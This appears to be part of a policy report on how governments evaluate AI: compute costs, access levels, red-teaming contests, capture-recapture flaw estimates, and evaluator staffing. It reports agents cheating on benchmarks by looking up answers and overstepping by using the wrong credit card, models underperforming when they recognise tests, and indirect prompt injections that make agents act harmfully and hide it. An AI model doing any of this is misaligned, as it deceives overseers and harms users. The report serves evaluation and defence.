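| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
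| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software tests show that their usual budgets already capture most of what the models can do. On the medical test, the 16,000-token budget was small, but a larger one still made almost no difference. UK AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. A model giving medical advice has no similar way to check its answers.

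The mathematics figure comes from only 12 tasks, and the gain varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous, since a model could submit up to 999 answers to a task and passed if any was right. In half the runs, the software reported whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Passing a model for any correct answer makes sense for hacking, where an attacker can try repeatedly and knows when an attack has worked. In medicine, it would overstate a system's performance, because a doctor cannot tell which of several confident answers is right.

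A model that fails a task after reaching its token limit might have failed with a higher one too. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its limit on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The analysis suggested that raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million would have made almost no difference, because the model was using up tokens without making progress. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more spending raised scores on Cybench but not reliably on BOTS v1, a test of defensive investigation, where the top scorer used about a tenth as many tokens as some lower scorers.

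An evaluator can publish the score at several compute budgets, increasing the budget until the score stops rising. UK AISI now tests at multiple budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives a reliable result. The extra testing can take more compute than it first appears. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgement, doubling the number of messages an agent could send often more than doubled its token use, partly because the agent kept processing its own growing history.

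For dangerous abilities, it seems reasonable to set the test budget by what an attacker could afford. A great many criminals could afford $168 for a successful break-in. A test that stopped at $20 to save public money would have produced a falsely reassuring result.

### Cheaper tests and what they lose

Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents solved, because these provide the most information about agents' ability. If agents have a probability *p* of solving a task, the information it provides is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks when half of them succeed. A task that 95 per cent of agents solve provides less than a fifth as much information as one that half of them solve.

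This removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks. In the worked example, it would cut the bill from $90,000 to between $27,000 and $50,000, assuming the dropped tasks cost as much as the others. The agents' rankings mostly stayed the same. Even in the hardest check, on agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, the best method of choosing tasks ordered about 90 per cent of pairs of agents correctly.

The actual scores were harder to predict. The best method explained 90 per cent of the variation in full scores with familiar agents, but only 65 per cent with unfamiliar scaffolds and 54 per cent when Ndzomga split the agents at random. A ministry choosing between two products might accept that, but a hospital that needs to know whether a product misses 5 or 15 per cent of pneumonia cases should not.

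The method also discards the tasks that almost no earlier agent could do, where a dangerous new ability would show up first. Every model before 2026 would have failed Zero Energy, so the method would have discarded it. And the method can't be used on a new test, because it needs results from earlier agents. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark at the start, to check for drift, and when capabilities change substantially. For a public body testing frontier models, that last condition may hold most of the time.

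Shi and colleagues shorten the runs instead. They train a program on records of earlier agents to predict whether an agent will succeed, and they stop the run once the program is confident. This saved 13 to 26 per cent of the agents' steps on three benchmarks. The predictions were right 89 to 97 per cent of the time, and agents' overall success rates changed by only one or two percentage points on average, since wrong predictions in opposite directions partly cancel. But because the program learned from older agents, it might stop a new agent that was about to succeed in an unfamiliar way.

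Stopping a run early also loses evidence about how an agent behaves. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their records and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and using the wrong credit card to book flights. An evaluator who had stopped those runs once success looked certain might have recorded a pass without noticing that the agent used the wrong card. Such shortcuts are best suited to routine comparisons, where the savings also matter most because evaluators run them so often.

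### Open and closed models

To test an open-weight model, an evaluator needs processors and people who can operate them. Suppose a server with eight specialised processors (GPUs) handles 20 rollouts at a time and each rollout takes half an hour. A GPU hour is one GPU working for an hour, so each rollout uses 0.2 GPU hours and 45,000 rollouts use 9,000. The developer cannot withdraw a copy that the evaluator has already downloaded, so other researchers can repeat the test years later on exactly the same model.

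A closed model runs on computers the developer controls. Anyone can usually buy access to a released model, but the developer's terms may restrict some tests, and safeguards may block them. Testing before release or without safeguards requires special permission. OpenAI permitted both for Zero Energy. According to Constantin, UK AISI had four days in mid-November to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and without its cyber safeguards. Twelve runs of that length fit into four days only if several run at once, so a short access period also requires more computing capacity. The same would apply to the 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409.

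UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not describe the public versions, which have safeguards turned on. The results show what the safeguards have to prevent and what someone who bypassed them could do.

An institute that can pay for enough computing may still not get permission to test a model. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Buying more processors would not have allowed institutes in Canada, Japan, India and elsewhere to test it.

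### What each level of access can establish

*Black-box* access lets an evaluator send inputs to a model and see its outputs. This is enough to measure accuracy, compare subgroups, estimate costs, and prove that a particular failure happens. The hospital needs only this access to find out how often the software misses pneumonia in very old patients.

With black-box tests, it is much harder to rule out a failure than to find one. An evaluator who tries 3,000 typical inputs and sees no failure can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A system used a million times a day could still fail almost a thousand times daily. Even that limit holds only for inputs like those tested, and a malicious user would look for unusual ones.

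A black-box tester may also be unsure which model they are testing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice while keeping the same address for requests. Some resellers of model access could also supply differently compressed versions under one name. Two evaluators could therefore get different scores from what looks like the same product.

A model may score low on a hacking test because it lacks the skill, because its safeguards stopped it, or because it recognised the test and underperformed. An evaluator can separate inability from the effect of safeguards by testing a version without them, and can look for signs that the model recognised the test if the developer also shares the model's written reasoning. Neither method requires the model's weights. Developers can therefore give evaluators useful access beyond an ordinary customer's without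 full disclosure, including permission to train the model further through an interface.

*White-box* access includes the weights and the calculations inside the model as it runs. It makes several further tests possible:

- The evaluator can take a digital fingerprint of the weights and later check whether another copy is identical.
- It can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which often finds failures far faster than guessing does.
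- It can retrain the model to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards.
- It can look for internal patterns that appear when the model recognises a test or holds back something it knows.

The last of these, searching for signs of deception, is the least dependable because researchers still understand only part of what happens inside large models. A pattern associated with deception would justify further investigation, but its absence would not prove the model honest. The weights also don't include a list of the training data, so an evaluator checking for contamination would want access to that data as well.

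White-box testing of a closed model requires the developer's permission and enough computing to run the calculations, whether the evaluator or the developer runs them. Any competent group with enough computing can run these tests on an open-weight model. Outsiders can therefore examine open-weight models more deeply than closed ones, although the most capable models are usually closed.

### Who supplies the computing and access

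The US National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme since 2024, gives researchers and students shared computing, data and tools. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put it into law. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, worries that otherwise "advanced AI research might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", Roll Call reports. As with the testing centre, a statute would make the programme more stable but would not fund it.

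The National Science Foundation (NSF) is expanding the system in the meantime. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the foundation is setting up an operations centre to widen access. The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run it jointly, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). NSF says a separate programme of state and regional hubs will serve researchers, students and educators. That programme will start with ten hubs, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). These programmes can supply processors for testing open models, but they can't give anyone permission to test an unreleased closed model.

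Britain's equivalent is the AI Research Resource, and UK AISI has priority access to it. Companies that do substantial AI research and development in the UK can apply for access through Sovereign AI, a government fund. The fund lists "trust & assurance" among its priorities, so a company that tests AI might qualify. But it also judges applicants on how they will grow and whether they need a significant amount of computing, and these criteria suit companies that build models more than companies that test them.

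Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, totaling over 67 million GPU hours. The average request was for up to 335,000 hours, about 37 times what the illustrative evaluation of open models would use.

The EU and its member states own and run supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC. Researchers, companies and public bodies in the EU and associated countries can apply to use them, and generally compete for a fixed amount of time. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also give credits for renting processors, mostly to university researchers. The credits last until they are spent or expire.

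Some company support reaches researchers through a public body. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, has a £27 million budget, and its backers include Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Granted AI, a software vendor. Recipients may get computing as well as money, without having to ask a developer directly.

| Supplier | Who can use it | For how long | Who can withdraw it |
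|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Researchers and students in the US | A fixed allocation, from a pilot programme | The NSF, or Congress by ending the funding |
| UK AI Research Resource | UK AISI, with priority; UK researchers and companies that apply | A fixed allocation for most users | The UK government |
| EU supercomputers | Users in the EU and associated countries | A fixed allocation | EuroHPC and the centre hosting the machine |
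| Commercial cloud credits | Mostly university researchers | Until the credits run out or expire | The cloud company, under its terms |
| Developers' credits and model access | Whomever the developer approves | As agreed with the developer | The developer, under the agreement |

Of the items in the table, only developers' credits always bring access to a closed model. They can also be very large. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. OpenAI has also promised access to its most capable relevant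 models.

*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies are contributing credits rather than cash. The lab cannot use the credits to pay scientists or buy laboratory equipment, and credits from one developer do not normally pay for a competitor's models. The credits probably also cost the companies less than their stated value, because a developer's price includes more than the expense of running the model. The announcement does not say how long the credits will last or on what terms the companies could withdraw them.

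The lab's job is to use AI for biosecurity, not to evaluate AI, so it can reasonably accept help that would be awkward for a testing body, which would then rely on the companies it tests to supply its tools. Ordinary evaluation costs little compared with the lab's credits. At the October exchange rate, OpenAI's £100 million would cover almost 1,500 evaluations like the $90,000 example.

The share of public computing that goes to evaluation is harder to establish. UK AISI has priority access to programmes worth £1.5 billion, but that figure covers all their users, so it is only an upper limit on what the institute uses. The $100 million for the American hubs likewise covers AI-enabled research of every kind. Sovereign AI's account of the 67 million GPU hours mentions frontier models, scientific discovery, computing infrastructure, cybersecurity tools and drug discovery, but not evaluation.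 These programmes could provide the figure by asking applicants whether they plan to build, use or test a system, and publishing the hours awarded for each purpose.

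## What do red-teaming prizes and bounties find, and what do they miss?

Prizes and bounties recruit outsiders who may think of flaws that an evaluator's own staff would not. In two large contests that the British and American testing centres supported in 2025, entrants made every model misbehave. Developers supply the models, sometimes before release, so a contest can also give outsiders access they could not buy. But the results are poor evidence of how often a system fails in ordinary use, or of how many flaws remain undiscovered.

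### Who pays when nobody finds a flaw

A bounty is a payment for each valid flaw, a prize goes to the best entrants in a contest, and a contracted red team is paid whatever it finds. An agency that hires a contractor for 2,000 hours at $100 an hour would pay $200,000 even if the contractor found nothing. If the agency instead offered a bounty of $1,000 a flaw, it would pay nothing when searchers found no flaws, and they would have worked unpaid. But 300 valid reports would cost it $300,000 unless it had capped its budget. With a prize fund of $50,000, the agency would know the cost in advance, but entrants who didn't win would be unpaid however many flaws they found.

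*Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021) describes this transfer of risk as a main attraction for governments, since an agency can set an ambitious goal and pay only for success. But the agency often keeps some of the risk. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $9 million on prize money for its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which machines competed to find and repair software flaws. More than half of that went to the seven finalists before the final, at $750,000 each, and the venue and computing cost extra.

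How an agency pays for testing also affects what it can learn when it receives no reports. If it pays a skilled team to search for 2,000 hours and the team finds nothing, that is some evidence that the system is sound, whereas a bounty may attract no reports because nobody looked.

The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 gave all US agencies broad authority to hold prize contests that further their missions. An agency therefore probably needs no new law to hold a red-teaming contest, though it does need money and staff. Crawford and Wulkan counted 814 federal contests from 2010 to 2020, with about $243 million in prizes, or roughly 0.02 per cent of federal research and development spending. Only 71 of these contests, with $21 million in prizes, concerned AI.

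### The main government-backed contests

In August 2023 the White House backed a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks against leading chatbots, and the winners received a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* records 17,469 conversations, averaging 9.4 messages each. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses* reports that entrants found it fairly hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to get false statements from them. The final report was written by people from Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped to organise the event, and from the AI developers Cohere and Google. They described their analysis as independent, in a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village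 Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, but gave the report to corporate partners for review before publishing it.

NIST worked with Humane Intelligence on a two-stage contest in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enter the online stage, part of NIST's pilot of combined testing methods. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the online stage's three scenarios, in which entrants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser get facts wrong, and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then chose a team from the 30 highest scorers to attack office software at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Companies had volunteered this software under rules described in Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI*.

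The Arlington team found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, but the government never released the report. *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant's blog post, confirms this and hints at a political reason by noting the date, January 2025, when the administration changed. There is good evidence that the report stayed unpublished, but only second-hand evidence about the motive.

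The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office used a bias bounty, which pays people for showing that a system treats groups unequally, in a spring 2024 exercise, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. In a later medical pilot, clinicians and health analysts compared how well three language models summarised patients' notes and gave medical advice. They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, about four per person, so the total may include false alarms and repeats. The department planned to turn the work into reusable test datasets, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*.

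Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held a contest on bias across nine countries and languages in late 2024, again with Humane Intelligence. Kennedy and colleagues say it produced data for building new benchmarks, which is useful for the many languages that lack good tests. However, their paper doesn't report how many flaws were found in Singapore or in either stage of the American contest, and several of its authors work for the organisers, so it is more useful for learning how to run such a contest than for judging how well one works.

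DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested AI tools for defence instead of looking for flaws in AI. Seven teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real software for the final in August 2025. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of them (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), at an average cost of about $152 a task. DARPA also describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws found, but that share would be 80 per cent. The finalists found another 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. At the semifinal a year earlier, DARPA (2024) counted 22 flaws found (37 per cent) and 15 repaired (25 per cent).

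The newest contests target AI agents. Gray Swan, a security company, runs them online with support from UK AISI and the US centre. Many of the attacks are *indirect prompt injections*, which hide instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by staff of Gray Swan and UK AISI, reports that these attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time in the spring 2025 contest, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks that entrants typed directly.

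For an attack to succeed in a second contest, held in late 2025, the agent had to do something harmful and usually also leave no sign of it in its final reply. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues found in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they reran a selection of the successful attacks, those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester with little time can therefore learn most by attacking the most robust model first.

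The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists further Gray Swan rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, and names both governments' centres as partners. Gray Swan's largest contest so far opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

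| Contest | Government backer | Entrants and prizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | White House | 2,244 people; a graphics card for winners | 2,702 submissions |
| Online stage, autumn 2024 | NIST | 457 people enrolled | No count in the organisers' paper |
| Arlington stage, October 2024 | NIST | 30 to 40 people | Report unpublished; reportedly 139 flaws |
| Singapore, late 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | People from nine countries | Data for new benchmarks |
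| Military medicine pilot | Pentagon | More than 200 people | More than 800 potential flaws |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, August 2025 | DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H | Seven teams; $8.5 million for the top three | 54 of 63 planted flaws found |
| Agent contest, March–April 2025 | UK AISI, with the US centre helping to judge | Almost 2,000 people; $171,800 | About 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts |
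| Agent contest, late 2025 | UK AISI, with the US centre helping to analyse | 464 people; $40,000 | 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts |

### Why a count of flaws is not a failure rate

In the spring 2025 contest, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4 per cent. The organisers' paper gives 12.7 per cent because it divides successes by user sessions, and one session can include many attempts. Neither figure measures how often the agents would fail a customer, since everyone in the contest was trying to make them fail.

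Entrants also decide whether to take part, what to attack and how hard to work. In the late 2025 contest they could switch freely between models and scenarios, and Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. An entrant who found a trick on one model could reuse it on the next. This may explain part of the high success rate against OpenAI's o3 in the spring contest, because the organisers added o3 late, after entrants had practised on other models.

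The ranking of models is better evidence than the attack success rates. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each entrant, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. The number of attackers had no clear relationship with the success rate, so the large gaps between models are probably real. The ranking applies only to the versions tested, most of which had extended reasoning turned off, and newer versions may resist attacks better or worse. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that developers had made their models substantially more robust since the company's first contest in September 2024.

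These success rates could overstate or understate the risk from real attackers. Entrants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to cause, advantages that real attackers rarely have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks. But real attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 63 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate per attempt, still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

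It is also unclear what counts as one flaw. The organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model in the same scenario, so changing a word produced a new entry. One person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked on nine models in 21 scenarios. A developer might describe these as 63 flaws, 21 flaws or one. Dziemian and colleagues grouped all the attempts by method into 27 strategies.

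DARPA could report a true detection rate because it knew how many flaws it had planted. An evaluator could do something similar by training hidden flaws into a model and counting how many the entrants find. The result would measure the entrants' skill, and it would apply to natural flaws only if those were about as hard to find as the planted ones.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Without planted flaws, an evaluator can estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between two separate searches. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

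Imagine that team A finds 40 flaws in a system and team B finds 30, with 12 in common. Team A has found 12 of team B's 30, or 40 per cent. If it has also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, its 40 flaws imply a total of 100:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The teams have found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain. The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- The system stays the same during both searches.
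- The judges can tell when two reports describe the same flaw.
- Finding a flaw does not make one team more or less likely to find it if the other team has.
- At least one of the teams is equally likely to find any of the flaws.

The last two assumptions rarely hold in red-teaming, because people read the same papers and try the same well-known tricks. Suppose a system has 200 flaws. Two independent teams that found 40 and 30 of them would have about six in common. If shared methods double the overlap to 12, the formula gives 100, half the true number. The calculation also leaves out flaws that neither team's methods can reach.

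Other errors push the estimate up instead. If one team works in English and the other in Malay, they may find only four flaws in common, and the formula gives 300. If the judges recognise only eight of the 12 matches, it gives 150. Chance also makes the estimate uncertain, even when every assumption holds. A standard correction for small samples gives 97, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 65 to 129.

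An evaluator whose teams use similar methods should therefore read the result as "probably at least 100". That estimate is still more informative than the count of 58, from which a reader might conclude that the developer has little left to fix.

### Designing a contest

Kennedy and colleagues want entry to be as open as possible. They argue that a developer's own testers are too alike and look mainly for the kinds of harm the developer has already defined. Experience with chatbots supports them to some extent, since the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But attacking AI agents takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has added beginners' exercises and training certificates in response. For an ordinary product, the relevant skill may not be technical. A radiologist who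 knows nothing about hacking could tell that an X-ray summary had left out a tumour.

Openness also raises a question of fairness. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, asks whether the public in these exercises is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". The spring 2025 prize fund averaged less than $100 per entrant, and much of it went to the people with the most successes. The developers received many examples of attacks on their own products.

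The way organisers award prizes affects what entrants look for. A prize for the most successes encourages an entrant to repeat one trick hundreds of times. The spring contest had such prizes, but Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* also lists $100 for each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed and $10,000 for over-refusals, which are harmless requests that an agent wrongly turns down. Each person's over-refusals had to differ meaningfully. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that the organisers at DEF CON in 2024 went further, asking for major flaws in a model instead of one-off successes and offering a grand prize for the best single submission. Paying for severity or novelty gives the developer more useful reports, but experts have to judge each one.

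People cannot judge all of the hundreds of thousands of attempts. In most scenarios of the late 2025 contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored its final reply from 0 to 10 on points such as concealment. A reply had to score above 7, a threshold the organisers based on earlier contests and did not tune on the new data. In the spring contest, entrants could appeal to human experts from the government institutes. Appeals tend to correct only wrong rejections, because entrants have no reason to challenge a wrong acceptance. Organisers who want an accurate count should also have people check a random sample of the accepted attacks.

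Bounty programmes commonly pay only the first person to report a flaw. This saves money and rewards speed, but organisers who discard the later reports lose the data on overlap that a capture-recapture estimate needs. They can refuse to pay for a duplicate and still record who found it, when, and whether that person had seen the earlier report. Asking entrants to log their hours, including those that produced nothing, would provide some of the missing information about effort.

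### What happens after a report

A reported flaw is useful only if somebody fixes it or warns the people it affects. DARPA's organisers passed the 18 real flaws to the software's maintainers, and the competing teams supplied 11 patches. Teams could collect prizes only if they agreed to release their systems as open source, so the public gets the tools as well as the results.

Attacks on AI models are harder to publish safely, because a developer usually cannot remove a weakness with one small repair. After the late 2025 contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the complete data to UK AISI and the US centre. It published only 95 successful attacks, all against an open model, and none of them worked on any closed model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that the US centre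 will use the data to improve its own security tests. A buyer can see how the models ranked but cannot check whether a developer has fixed what the entrants found. Repeating the old attacks on each new version and publishing the success rate would let buyers check this without revealing the attacks, though a developer could train its model to resist those attacks and little else.

Gray Swan runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without safeguards, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements that bar them from discussing the results. Secrecy is reasonable while a dangerous flaw is unfixed. Without a time limit, however, a developer could use the agreement to keep the finding secret indefinitely, and the Arlington report suggests that a government sponsor can do the same. Sponsors could reduce this risk by agreeing on a publication date before the contest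 starts.

### Legal protection for testers and the flaw-reporting bill

Contestants have the developer's permission to attack its system within the contest's rules. Gray Swan, for instance, requires a person to stay in charge of every agent under test and bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. A researcher who tests a released product independently has no such permission. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research.

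In a 2024 paper that Kennedy and colleagues cite, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that leading developers' terms of service, and the way the companies enforced them, discouraged honest testing. For example, a ban on bypassing safeguards applies to researchers as well as criminals, and a company can close the account of anyone it catches doing so. As a remedy, they asked developers to offer a *safe harbour* with two parts. The legal part is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow set disclosure rules. The technical part is a promise not to suspend their accounts for that testing.

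One difficulty is that criminals can claim to be researchers. A developer could require testers to register, but then it would be choosing its own critics. If a university or public body approved the testers instead, the developer would know whom to trust without having a veto. The promise would also remain voluntary and revocable unless a law required it or a government made it a condition of buying the product.

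Congress has concentrated on collecting reports of AI flaws. Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) on 18 June with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor. The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. Under the bill, NIST would run a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking flaws, including a national database that it could maintain itself or hand to a university or research institution. NIST would also bring together companies, researchers and civil society groups to agree on definitions, measures of severity, and norms for when to make a flaw public. It would report the results to Congress within three years.

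The U.S. House committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw broadly, as a condition or behaviour that allows a system to violate an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition requires neither malicious intent nor actual harm, so X-ray software that misses pneumonia in very old patients could qualify before it harmed anyone. A shared database would help evaluators spot the same flaw in several products. But they could not calculate failure rates from it, because a popular product with many testers would collect more reports than a worse one with few.

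The Ross bill authorises no money for the programme and does not require developers to answer a report or fix the flaw. It also contains no safe harbour. A researcher who found a serious flaw by bypassing a chatbot's safeguards could report it officially, but the developer could still close their account for the bypass. A draft House defence bill from May 2026 does include protected disclosures, but only in a reporting programme for the Pentagon's AI, according to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

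## Who is qualified to evaluate AI, and why are there too few of them?

Volunteers can find flaws in an AI system, but a public evaluator also needs people to decide what to test, build the test, run it and explain the results. No single profession covers all of these skills. The evidence that such people are scarce comes mostly from pay data and employers' opinions, because there are very few figures on unfilled posts.

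### The jobs in one evaluation

To find out whether an AI agent could break into a hospital's computer network and alter patients' records, a public evaluator would need to do at least eight jobs.

| Job | Work in this evaluation | Useful background |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the question | Decide what counts as a successful attack and what decision the result will inform | Security policy, regulation or hospital management |
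| Writing tasks | Design the steps of the attack and a way to check each one | Professional security testing |
| Building the test environment | Set up a realistic copy of the network that the agent cannot escape | Software and network engineering |
| Drawing out full ability | Give the agent good tools, clear instructions and enough computing | Hands-on research with language models |
| Statistics | Choose the number of tasks and runs, and calculate the uncertainty | A degree in a quantitative subject |
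| Subject expertise | Judge whether staff would notice an altered record before it harmed someone | Clinical work or hospital IT |
| Security | Protect the model and the secret tasks, and contain the agent | Information security, often with official vetting |
| Reporting | Explain the result to officials without helping attackers | Technical writing and knowledge of policy |

One person can do several of these jobs, but a mistake in any of them can invalidate the evaluation. For example, if the agent has poor tools, it may fail for that reason alone, and the network will look safe.

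Some evaluation jobs take much longer to learn than others. A specialist doctor trains for a decade or more, but nobody has been attacking modern chatbots for long. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at UK AISI, was 25 in May 2026, according to The New York Times. His team had recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides its technical work between research scientists, who choose the questions and design the experiments, and research engineers, who build the software that runs them. Its job advert *Misuse Red Team*, with a deadline in September 2026, lists research experience with language models, publications at leading conferences and well-written research code, but no qualification in evaluation.

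Public evaluators seem to need engineers at least as much as scientists. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 senior appointments at UK AISI, which the department reported between April and October 2025. Seven have software or research engineering titles, and only one is a research scientist. The rest include a head of testing, a data scientist and a chief information security officer.

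Security vetting limits who can do the most sensitive work. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, the institute can hire almost any nationality for technical roles, and some roles need no vetting. But Developed Vetting, which gives access to the most secret material, usually requires at least ten years' residence in the UK. A foreign expert could start testing chatbots fairly soon but still be unable to work on classified evaluations for years.

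### Staff, vacancies and departures

UK AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff, according to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the British science department. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the institute had roughly 100 staff in total, so either at least one figure is imprecise or the two count different people.

There are no comparable staff counts for CAISI or the EU's AI Office. ABC News calls the American centre "tiny" and says it has lost staff, but gives no headcount. Its budget limits its size, since the maximum of $10 million would pay about 50 people at UK AISI's top ordinary salary of about $195,000, with nothing left for computing. A total headcount for the AI Office would be hard to compare with CAISI's or UK AISI's, because the office also enforces the AI Act.

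The figures on vacancies are no better. The AI Security Institute's job board listed eight openings in October 2026. At least four, including one for a research director, were invitations to express interest, each of which could lead to several jobs or none. Eight vacancies would be unremarkable for an organisation of more than 100 people. Figures on how long posts stay empty and how many candidates turn down an offer would be more informative.

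Several of the institute's leaders have changed. Its careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. An interim director led the institute in May 2026, but by the end of November it had two directors, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These changes don't show how many ordinary researchers leave each year, or where they go.

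### Government pay and company pay

UK AISI pays its technical staff far more than the usual rate for their civil service grades by adding a technical allowance to their base salaries. The table gives the pay bands in the September 2026 advert.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
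| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The institute also pays a pension contribution worth 28.97 per cent of base salary, or about £21,600 at the top two levels.

AI companies pay much more. The New York Times reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to do what some called a government "tour of duty". The article doesn't specify how many people did this or whether the packages covered one year or several. A $2 million package would pay about ten times the institute's top salary if it covered one year, and about two and a half times that salary per year if it covered four.

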